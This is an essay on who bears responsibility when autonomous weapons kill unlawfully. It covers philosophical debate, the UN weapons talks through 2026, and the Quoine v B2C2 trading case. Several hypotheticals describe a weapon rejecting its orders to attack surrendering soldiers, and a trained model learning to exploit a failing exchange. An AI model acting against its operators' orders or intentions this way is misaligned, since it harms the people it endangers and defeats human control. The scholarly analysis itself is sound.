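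Himmelreich (2019) defends the commander's responsibility for autonomous weapons by examining control. He grants that such weapons decide, but only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a red light. In his view, a commander can control whether the weapon causes harm if she has a real choice whether to deploy it and only deployment carries the risk. He compares her to a murderer who leaves it to chance which of two people dies, and who can't excuse himself by saying he had hoped for the other victim. Some would object that the commander is responsible only indirectly, through her earlier decision. Himmelreich replies that if this is a problem, it has little to do with autonomous weapons.

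These replies remove the exclusion assumption but do not show that someone is always to blame. Suppose a commander has chosen her soldiers carefully, trained them well and supervised them, but one of them murders a prisoner and nothing could have warned her. He is to blame, and she is not. If we replace him with a weapon that cannot be blamed, nobody is to blame, even though we have not assumed that his choice cleared her.

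A defender of Sparrow could use this comparison to make a better argument. Commanders give up full control whether they send human soldiers or Sparrow's weapon, but only the soldiers can answer for what they do. This argument needs only the premise that some massacres will come without warning.

But the commander's excuse doesn't depend on the weapon's motives either. If a sensor fault that no one could have expected made the aircraft bomb the column, the soldiers would still be killed and nobody would be to blame. In both cases the commander is excused because she took care and could not have expected the attack. Matthias relies on the same kind of excuse, and it raises the same question about what the humans should have foreseen. An officer who sends out a weapon that can reject its orders for its own reasons can hardly say she had no idea it might do so.

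### Whose reasons were they?

The motives also raise a difficulty inside Sparrow's own account. He says that a fully autonomous agent has, in some sense, chosen its ends for itself, unlike one whose actions are determined by the ends of others. But in another footnote he explains that the weapon need not think anything like "I will frighten them". Its reasons may result from a complex calculation that weighs factors it was programmed to consider, and his description shows how an observer would interpret that result. He refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which makes sense of a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. To make the case realistic, he suggests that an army might program its weapons to attack enemy morale, preserve its own strength or gather information about new munitions.

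This is functional attribution, so the ends belong to the army. If programmers gave weight to enemy fear and too little to protecting prisoners, the bombing follows from their choices, and the weapon was not fully autonomous by Sparrow's own definition. To excuse them, Sparrow would need a weapon that had formed its own ends. That would require literal attribution, which an observer's interpretation does not establish. A weapon that had greatly changed its aims through learning would be a harder case, though even then somebody decided to let it revise its aims while in service.

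Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that the weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, with no middle ground. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may have rights and interests, so reprogramming it or making it fight for us could be a serious wrong. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard favours the view that the weapon is not an agent. He regards it as a set of collective decision procedures, like a social institution, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether they run in software or in an office building full of workers.

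He also warns that describing the weapon's actions as radically separate from human decisions can create a liability shield, because it gives designers and soldiers less reason to ask whether they or their colleagues were at fault. Accident investigators who stop at "the weapon chose to" have not examined the training, the testing or the orders.

Child soldiers are Sparrow's best answer to the claim that there is no middle ground. A ten-year-old makes real choices without bearing an adult's responsibility for them, so the middle category is coherent. But the comparison may not support his conclusion. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. People readily hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted unjust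 killings, but Simpson and Müller think negligence would be enough to make someone responsible, as when someone lets a learner drive alone.

They accept that children can create a responsibility gap in other cases. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If we presume that their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. Kony differs from the parents because he handed out the weapons and knew what was likely to follow. An army that sends a robot into battle also supplies the weapons, and it also knows what is likely to follow, at least if it knows that the robot's judgment is poor.

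### Is it still unfair to the officer?

Without the exclusion assumption, blaming the officer is not always unfair. It is fair if she knew that the weapon sometimes attacked people who had surrendered, could have used something else, and launched it anyway. She could reasonably object, though, if her superiors ordered her to use it or assured her, after proper tests, that it recognised surrender. Himmelreich's defence covers only a commander who had a real choice. In the other cases, the people who approved the weapon or gave the order may be to blame. If they too took reasonable care, punishing the officer would make her a scapegoat.

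Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, try to remove the unfairness by having someone consent to responsibility. They accept most of Sparrow's premises, including that the programmer is not responsible for a truly autonomous robot and that punishing a machine without feelings is pointless. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of high rank, such as a president or general, publicly accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. In exchange for the prestige and power of the office, that person would answer for the robots. A ship's captain already answers for her officers' misconduct, even when nobody can trace a clear causal chain from her to it. If no one will accept responsibility, nobody should deploy the robots.

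They defend the scheme mainly by its effects on the person who signs. She would have good reason to check that the robots obey the rules of war, and to refuse to sign if she was unsure. They expect volunteers to become rarer as people learn from disasters, whereas a cynic would expect a new volunteer after every massacre. They would also credit her when the robots behave well, so that she isn't only a target for anger.

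The proposal satisfies one wording of Sparrow's condition, that someone should "accept responsibility" for the decision to take an enemy's life. But agreeing to bear a punishment differs from deserving it. A mother who promised in advance to serve any prison sentence her adult son received would not become guilty of a robbery he committed. The case for blaming the general is stronger, because she also decides whether the weapon flies. Her signature matters mainly as evidence that she was told about the risk. If the weapon commits a massacre that no reasonable person could have expected, the blank check ensures that someone must answer for it and bear the punishment, but leaves open whether she deserves blame. Sparrow rejected assigning responsibility to the officer as unfair. Champagne and Tonkens agree that merely assigning it would be unfair, but they think her free and informed consent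 makes it fair.

### How many wrongful deaths are tolerable?

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow is asking the wrong question. They treat a military robot like a bridge. A bridge's tolerance level, in their terms, is how reliably it should withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. If it collapses under a load it should have borne, the engineer, the inspector or a driver who ignored the weight limit is to blame. If it collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

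For weapons, this makes public authorities responsible for regulating them, engineers for building them to the required standard, and commanders for using them only within approved limits. There would still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They accept this small responsibility gap, provided the risk that causes it is fair to impose.

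Low numbers alone don't make it fair. They adapt a comparison of policies from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Expose a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
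| Free half from risk | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Exposing a minority saves more lives than protecting everyone equally, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before. Freeing half the population from the risk is also unequal, but it makes no one worse off. Simpson and Müller compare robots to this last policy, because soldiers who stay at home escape the risk entirely and enemy civilians face less risk than they would from a human army. They therefore argue that robots must endanger enemy non-combatants less than an all-human force would, and as little as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, for instance in air-to-air combat, under water or against armoured vehicles with distinctive shapes and heat signatures, so they favour regulation over a ban.

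Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, criticizes similar reasoning by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that robots may be able to follow the rules of war better than human soldiers. Sparrow says that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others kill three, since the rules require perfection even if soldiers rarely achieve it. He also responds to people who cite civilians' preferences, saying that a choice between robots and a more dangerous human army is close to coercion when both belong to a foreign force that has brought the war to the civilians' homes.

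The objection about coercion has some force against Simpson and Müller too, since their comparison starts from a human army's attack. A government already at war could use it to decide whether to send robots or human soldiers, but it cannot justify the fighting. They concede that robots might make governments too ready to go to war. If that happened, civilians could face more risk overall, even with less risk in each war.

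*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, raises another objection. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it commits fewer crimes than any before it, and then one of its soldiers commits a war crime. Nobody would say that he deserves no blame because the battalion met its safety target. That is correct, but the soldier can bear the blame. Unless the weapon can too, the low rate of crimes still matters to whether the people who sent it acted wrongly.

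### Could we punish the weapon after all?

The essay in The Gradient argues that a weapon could bear the blame. Robots that work well among people will have to learn from moral criticism, as people do, so engineers should give them "machine guilt", a state that records that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and changes later behaviour accordingly. The machine need not feel anything. The essay holds that a robot deserves blame within the field it was trained for if it can do wrong, acknowledge this when blamed, and change. Disabling or destroying it would then have some of the benefits of punishment, such as expressing condemnation and teaching the robot and others not to repeat the act.

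The essay grants that this may not be punishment in the strict sense, which requires harming the offender. It treats the lack of harm as an advantage, since we can have the good effects without the pain. It even allows that designers could leave out the penalty and make the robot correct itself when told of its error.

That last concession weakens the case. If a message is enough to correct the robot, the penalty adds only a public gesture, and treating that penalty as full accountability would shield the generals, just as retraining the elevator would shield its manufacturer. Correcting the robot is worthwhile, but somebody still has to explain why it was flying armed missions before it had learned to accept a surrender.

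### From responsibility to respect

In his 2016 article, Sparrow acknowledges that his argument about responsibility is controversial, and he suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the article uses. Some of the weapons that armies are planning will probably have no agency, and he says we should arguably see them as carrying out the intentions of the people who command their use. Such weapons lack much of what made his 2007 case distinctive, because they make no choices that could excuse anyone.

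Sparrow still opposes autonomous weapons, but now mainly for another reason. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war we have to treat our enemies as persons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away may meet this requirement without knowing whom she will kill, so distance and ignorance alone do not rule out respect. But what counts as respectful depends partly on shared social understandings, as with the treatment of corpses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this as a widespread belief that sending a machine to kill someone shows contempt for that person's life.

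Simpson and Müller had already answered an objection of this kind. They say that people got used to artillery and no longer think it more disrespectful than killing face to face, and that revulsion at robots will probably fade too as they become ordinary. Sparrow concedes that resting the case on convention makes it weaker than critics of these weapons might like. He still thinks it is strong enough to support an international treaty banning the weapons, even when everyone can hold an officer responsible for every death.

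## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have argued about whether any court could convict someone, or make someone pay compensation, after an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. This is a more practical question than Sparrow's argument about surrendering soldiers, which concerns what people deserve. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned of an "accountability gap" in November 2012. A year later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

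In April 2015, shortly before one of the UN meetings, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published their full argument in *Mind the Gap*, a report on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. The report examines the ways to hold someone accountable for an unlawful killing by such a weapon, finds that almost none would work, and calls for a ban.

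### The officer who launches the weapon

Human Rights Watch accepts that a robot could commit the act behind a war crime, such as killing a soldier who has surrendered, but says the mental element would be missing because the robot "would lack intentionality". International courts also generally try only human beings.

According to Human Rights Watch, an officer who deployed an autonomous weapon would be directly guilty only if she intended to commit a crime with it, such as killing civilians. If she meant no harm and did not foresee the attack, the court would have to acquit her. Even if someone did have criminal intent, it might be hard to prove who, because the operator and the programmers each give the weapon something like orders and can blame each other.

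Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who knows that her weapon always fires on people with raised hands therefore can't plead that she hoped it wouldn't this time. The case is harder when an officer knowingly takes a serious risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires more. This leaves a gap in responsibility, but the gap isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since it also protects an officer who is reckless with artillery.

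Human Rights Watch next considers command responsibility, the rule that lets courts convict superiors over their subordinates' crimes. It finds four obstacles:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a robot can't, because it has no mental state.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. Under the case law Human Rights Watch cites, she needs to have received information alarming enough to call for an inquiry.
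- She must have been able to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may attack too fast for anyone to stop it.
- She must have had effective control, which she may lose when communications fail.

A court cannot convict a robot in a soldier's place, so Human Rights Watch expects an "accountability-free period" in which robots could repeatedly kill unlawfully until somebody had reason to suspect them.

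Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, had already addressed much of this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He held that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is accountable for that decision, as she is with any other weapon. On this view, command responsibility is the wrong doctrine because it concerns how a commander supervises others, whereas launching an autonomous weapon, like firing a missile, is her own attack.

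Human Rights Watch considered the comparison with an ordinary weapon and replied that it changes nothing, since the operator would probably not have foreseen the civilian deaths. But that depends on what she has to foresee. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where", and an officer can know this about a weapon before she launches it. The law of war requires people who plan attacks to take feasible precautions, and sending such a weapon into a town could breach that duty even if she does not intend to kill civilians. However, such carelessness is often not a war crime, so she may have broken the law and still not face a criminal trial.

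Two of the four obstacles also seem weaker than Human Rights Watch claims. The first arises because the group treats the robot as a soldier when applying the doctrine, then as a machine when arguing that the doctrine fails. States could remove this obstacle with a rule that treats the robot's act as if it were a soldier's crime, though prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander knew.

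On knowledge, Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming. It seems it should. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, his commander learns little about the rest of the army, but if ten thousand drones run the same software, one unlawful attack is a reason to ground them all. Commanders could then be on notice sooner than with human troops, if somebody reports the first attack.

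### Suing the army or the maker

Victims could try to sue instead. Human Rights Watch examined American law, reasoning that people who could not win there would probably not win elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over its policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of weapons. It is also immune from suits over combat and over events in foreign countries. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988, the immunity for combat prevented the victims' heirs from suing. Britain's Supreme Court has let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government, but not over high-level policy or decisions made in the heat of battle.

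Manufacturers share much of this immunity. A victim can't sue over a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker did not hide a danger from the government. Courts also protected the maker of the system that shot down the airliner and the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces on the Kuwaiti-Saudi border, because both cases arose from combat.

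Even if the weapon's maker had no immunity, the victim would still have to show that the weapon was defective. Civilian deaths don't prove a defect, since the law of war tolerates some incidental deaths in a proportionate attack. American courts have been reluctant to find manufacturing defects in software, because making it produces nothing tangible. Under one test, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Under another, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer design, but there may be no other design to compare with a new weapon.

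These obstacles are serious, but most have little to do with autonomy. People operated the warship, and people fly the helicopters whose makers have had the same protection. Even if states banned autonomous weapons, the family of someone killed by an ordinary missile would still lose in court. The difficulty of proving a defect in a learning system is a better reason to think autonomous weapons pose a special problem, though Europe's new product liability rules show that lawmakers can reduce that difficulty.

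Human Rights Watch also rejects a fund that would compensate victims without proof of fault. It doubts that many governments would agree to one and, more fundamentally, objects that paying a victim is not the same as recognizing that somebody wronged her.

### A principle everyone accepted

In 2019 the members of the Convention adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. They agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that accountability should be ensured through a responsible chain of human command and control. They also agreed that policy measures should not anthropomorphize these technologies, a principle that bears directly on the language of intent.

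The principles are not binding and don't specify which human is responsible. But Russia and the United States accepted them along with the other states, so neither can easily blame a weapon afterwards. California later made a similar rule binding in civil suits.

Later drafts kept the idea. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) described it in October 2025, in *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, as a notion that states shared. The GGE on LAWS is the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems that has carried on the talks. Its *Rolling text* (2025) set out provisional wording that December, on the understanding that no part had consensus until all of it did. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's continued recognition that neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines. The draft's next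 paragraph again referred to a chain of human command and control.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes its description of the weapons in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description is functional, so it leaves out the machine's motives.

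According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report from the talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to keep measures on accountability and requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Its list of what states then cut includes all four requirements but not the accountability measures.

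Those cuts matter for responsibility because, to convict a commander, prosecutors have to show what she knew, and to do that they need to know what the weapon did and why. Traceability may matter even more because of the new definition. Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the parts that spot a target, confirm it and fire may change from one attack to the next. Without good records, an investigator might not be able to tell which machines took part in the attack, let alone who was in charge of them.

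States also removed references to design and development, which takes attention away from the companies and officials who build the weapons. They narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war, so it no longer refers to human rights law. Human Rights Watch had based part of its 2015 case on human rights law, which still gives victims a right to a remedy.

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond the existing law of war, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

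### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing. By September, 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's 128 members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. However, the Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support.

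The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and finished early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the group will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed".

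The positions below come from Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press; The Guardian, as relayed in Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*; and a second Anews article.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Around 100 states | Binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations |
| Russia | Against a mandate to negotiate a treaty; led the opposition and stalled from the first day |
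| United States | Unwilling to commit to a binding protocol, but its diplomats looked for wording that everyone could accept |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | A non-binding agreement |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest |

The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Some states that opposed a treaty argued that existing law was enough, while its supporters said these weapons raised entirely new problems.

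### Can a government blame the weapon?

A government has little to gain from saying that its weapon made the decision. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state at war is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the rule. Nobody has to prove what a particular soldier intended. Although the weapon isn't a person, people in the state's forces launched it, and the state is responsible for that as it is for a shell that lands off target. Comparing the weapon to a disobedient soldier wouldn't help the government either, because a state is also responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. Human Rights Watch agrees that state responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily".

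A government can still use a machine's error to argue that it broke no rule. The law of war does not forbid every attack that kills civilians, and lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state. The government has a better defence if it says that a sensor failed in a way nobody could have expected than if it says that the weapon chose the target, because people would then ask why anyone fielded such a weapon.

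The United States gave a partly technical explanation of this kind for a strike that did not involve autonomous weapons. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building. An electronic system on the aircraft had failed, cutting off video and messages, and when the crew entered the target's coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an open field. They then fired on the hospital because it resembled the description they had been given.

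General Joseph Votel presented the findings in April 2016 and blamed human errors, faulty procedures and equipment failures. The investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but did not find a war crime, a label that Votel said was typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people, none through a criminal trial. Nobody attributed intent to the aircraft that hit the hospital. The lack of human intent did more than the equipment failures to keep the case out of a criminal court.

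The Kunduz case supports Human Rights Watch's argument by showing that people can break the law of war, kill dozens of patients and staff, and face no criminal charge. But it also weakens the argument, because this happened with people choosing every target. Human Rights Watch can reply that autonomous weapons would make such cases much more common. Some soldiers who kill civilians do so intentionally, and courts can convict them. If machines did the killing, prosecutors would often have nobody to charge, unless a commander had used the machine to commit murder or ignored warnings about it.

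Some lawyers worry that talk of a responsibility gap helps governments. If campaigners keep saying that the law cannot reach anyone when an autonomous weapon kills, a defence ministry may quote them after a massacre. The worry is reasonable for criminal law, where "there is a gap" can easily become "nothing could have been done". In Geneva, however, governments that resisted a treaty said that existing law was sufficient, so they would have trouble arguing later that it did not cover their weapons. Campaigners can avoid the danger by specifying that the gap is mostly in criminal punishment for people who were careless or reckless, and does not extend to the state's own responsibility.

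But state responsibility punishes no one. Human Rights Watch quotes the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". When a state pays compensation, the money comes from its taxpayers, and the officer who ignored the warnings may be promoted. States also often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. The Navy's own investigators had found that the radar and combat system worked on the ship that shot down the plane, and that the crew misread what the system showed.

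Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, thinks that states should nevertheless bear the main burden. In *War Torts* (2016) she accepts that an autonomous weapon may commit serious violations for which no individual is criminally liable, and proposes that states should have to pay for them, much as companies pay for accidents their activities cause. Her proposal would compensate victims who might otherwise get nothing, and would give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons. It would not condemn a guilty person, as Human Rights Watch wants, but a trial could not fairly do so either if nobody was guilty.

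The Red Cross proposal would cover some of the cases in between. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, an officer could no longer excuse herself by saying that nobody could have predicted what her weapon would do, because using such a weapon would itself be illegal. Criminal punishment would also require states to make that use a crime. If the treaty covered development as well as use, the ban would also apply to the officials who bought the weapon. In the September text, however, states removed both the predictability requirement and the references to development.

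## Quoine v B2C2, where a court looked for a trading program's knowledge in its programmer

Judges in Singapore had to decide what one side of a trade had known, much as prosecutors would have to prove what a commander knew about her weapon to convict her after an unlawful attack. Two computer programs had made the trade at an absurd price around midnight, when nobody was watching. Under the law of mistake, the trade's validity depended partly on whether the side that gained had known of the other side's error, so the judges asked what that side's programmer had known.

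### How one ether came to cost ten bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users could find someone to trade with. One of its programs set its prices using those on other exchanges. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. No alert went out, because the notification for such errors was switched off.

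Quoine had accounted for about 98% of the market-making, so the supply of offers slowly ran down over the next six days. Late on 19 April, the shortage disrupted a second program, which used the offers on Quoine's own exchange to check whether customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether could repay it. The program calculated that two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, could no longer cover their loans, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

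Ether had been trading at about 0.04 bitcoin. Pulsar first bought at close to that price, which climbed to 1 bitcoin as the cheaper offers ran out. At 11.52 pm GMT the best remaining offers were from B2C2, an English trading firm, at 10 bitcoin or slightly less. In 13 trades (the trial judge counted seven), B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. B2C2's software valued a bitcoin at $1,200, so the windfall was roughly $3.7 million.

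Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because it did not check whether a customer could pay. Quoine's chief technology officer attributed the missing check to poor design. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible".

### Why the program asked for ten

Maxime Boonen, a founder of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading software. To set a price, the program looked at the 20 best offers on an exchange. If there were too few, it could not calculate a price and would stop. Boonen wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he had it add an invented "deep price" to its list. This price was close to infinity at first, later about 50 bitcoin for one ether, and 10 from June 2016. The program regularly made offers at its deep prices, and other traders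 normally ignored them because better ones were available.

Quoine said this was a trap. Its expert argued that exchanges were less likely to reject an offer at 10 than at a higher price, so the change made it more likely that somebody would end up paying. Boonen agreed that he had wanted exchanges to accept his orders. But he said his main aim was to protect B2C2 if it sold while something very strange was happening in the market, and that he had picked a price the firm would not regret. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, believed Boonen. He called the programming opportunistic but found nothing sinister in giving oneself a chance to profit from an unlikely event.

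### The programmer's mind

Singapore's law usually holds people to a bargain they misunderstood, but not if the other side knew of the mistake. In an earlier case, an employee of an online shop accidentally cut the price of a printer from $3,854 to $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before anyone corrected it. Some buyers sued for their printers and lost because the courts found they had known the price was wrong. Actual knowledge, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious, makes the contract void. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

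At B2C2, nobody knew about the trades until they had happened. Thorley compared the firm's software to a kitchen blender, which does what it does without knowing why. He held that a court has to look for the knowledge of whoever caused the machine to work as it did, which is the cook for a blender and the programmer for trading software. Quoine had also argued that trading programs should be treated as legal agents of the companies that use them. Thorley declined to rule on the relationship between programs and the people behind them.

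In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's approach. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. The court looks at the whole period from the writing of the program to the trade, and it also considers what the person running the program knew. A company that discovers a fault and leaves its program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on the programmer's innocence.

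The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected to Thorley's ruling. They wrote that a company trading by computer never knows about a deal as it happens, so the law of mistake would never apply to it. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to foresee errors. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had in mind the type of mistake, not its details. Matthias's critics similarly argue that a maker need foresee only the kind of harm a learning machine may do.

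Quoine could not prove even this. The majority doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, because the two customers had ordered to buy at the best available price and had done so. The customers' error was to assume that the exchange would work. That was enough to defeat Quoine's argument under the common law. The judges left open whether equity, the more flexible body of rules under which courts set contracts aside for unconscionable conduct, might reach further, so they also considered what Boonen knew. They found that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", starting with Quoine's failed program and ending with a sale at 10 bitcoin. He had not foreseen this, so B2C2 had not known of any mistake and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

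The court left the amount of compensation for a later stage. Thorley had already refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much in the meantime.

Ignoring a machine's supposed mind and looking at the humans does not always help the person the machine harmed. The court did that here, and the programmer, Boonen, knew of no mistake. The outcome seems tolerable because the loss fell on Quoine, whose own oversight had started the trouble, but the rule did not depend on that oversight. The dissent gives the example of a mouse eating through the cable to the pricing program. Boonen would have known just as little in that case, and the trades would presumably have stood, though nobody was at fault.

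### Lord Mance's test

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He pointed to an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had set the email aside because B2C2 sent it after the trades, so it did not show what B2C2 knew at the time. Lord Mance thought it showed that anyone who saw the trades would know at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could have confirmed in a second that nothing extraordinary had happened to the price of ether.

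Lord Mance thought the majority's question was almost impossible to answer in Quoine's favour. A programmer can't know in advance that a particular error will occur on a particular night. Quoine therefore had to show that the programmer, Boonen, believed no trade at his price could ever happen except by mistake, and Boonen could always answer that he had been thinking of some freak market event. Lord Mance objected that this approach ignores the state of the market at the time of the trade, which usually reveals a mistake.

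He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have attributed the trades to anything but a gross error. If not, he thought a court should be able to undo them, provided this did not harm the other side or third parties. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every malfunction.

Like the majority, he did not attribute any knowledge to the program. But his test comes close to as-if attribution, because it treats the trade as though an informed human had been present. Under this test, a court can decide who keeps the money without finding that anyone at B2C2 did wrong that night. In his view, B2C2's conduct became unconscionable only when it learned what had happened and kept the windfall.

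The majority called such an imaginary human "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a final check of each deal. This reasoning has some force, since traders need to know whether a deal is final. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Quoine could also have protected itself in its terms. In March 2017 it had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it never told users that this changed their contract, so the judges held that the contract was unchanged. The majority doubted that the warning would have covered these trades anyway.

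Lord Mance answered that courts still help people who are mistaken or misled, even though those people could often have protected themselves with a better contract. I find him more persuasive on these facts, because B2C2 never disputed that the price was far from the market price, and it gave up nothing of comparable value.

Boonen defended the price in court. He had not thought it irrational when he set it, and he considered the profit rightfully his. But the email shows how the trades looked to B2C2 the next morning.

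### A price that nobody chose

Both courts tied their reasoning to "deterministic" programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal used the word to mean both that a program always produces the same output from the same input and that it cannot develop its own responses. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". He also quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who said in a 2018 patent case that courts can identify the governing mind of a corporation and will no doubt be able to do the same for robots.

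A trained neural network can fit one meaning without the other, because it can give the same output every time even though nobody wrote its responses. Boonen's knowledge was easy to examine because he had chosen the number 10 and could explain why. If a network had learned to quote 10 bitcoin, the majority's first question, why the programmer programmed that output, would have no answer.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a model to maximise profit, and the model had learned to recognise a failing exchange and raise its prices there. Quoine accused Boonen of doing this deliberately. The table applies both tests to this and other cases, assuming that the mistake is of the right kind and that no third party would suffer.

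| Case | Majority's rule | Lord Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Boonen's program, as it happened | Trades stand | Quoine can cancel |
| Boonen writes code to exploit failing exchanges | Quoine can cancel | Quoine can cancel |
| Boonen notices the fault on 15 April and leaves the program running to profit from it | Quoine can cancel | Quoine can cancel |
| A model learns the trick, and nobody at B2C2 knows or should know | Trades stand | Quoine can cancel |

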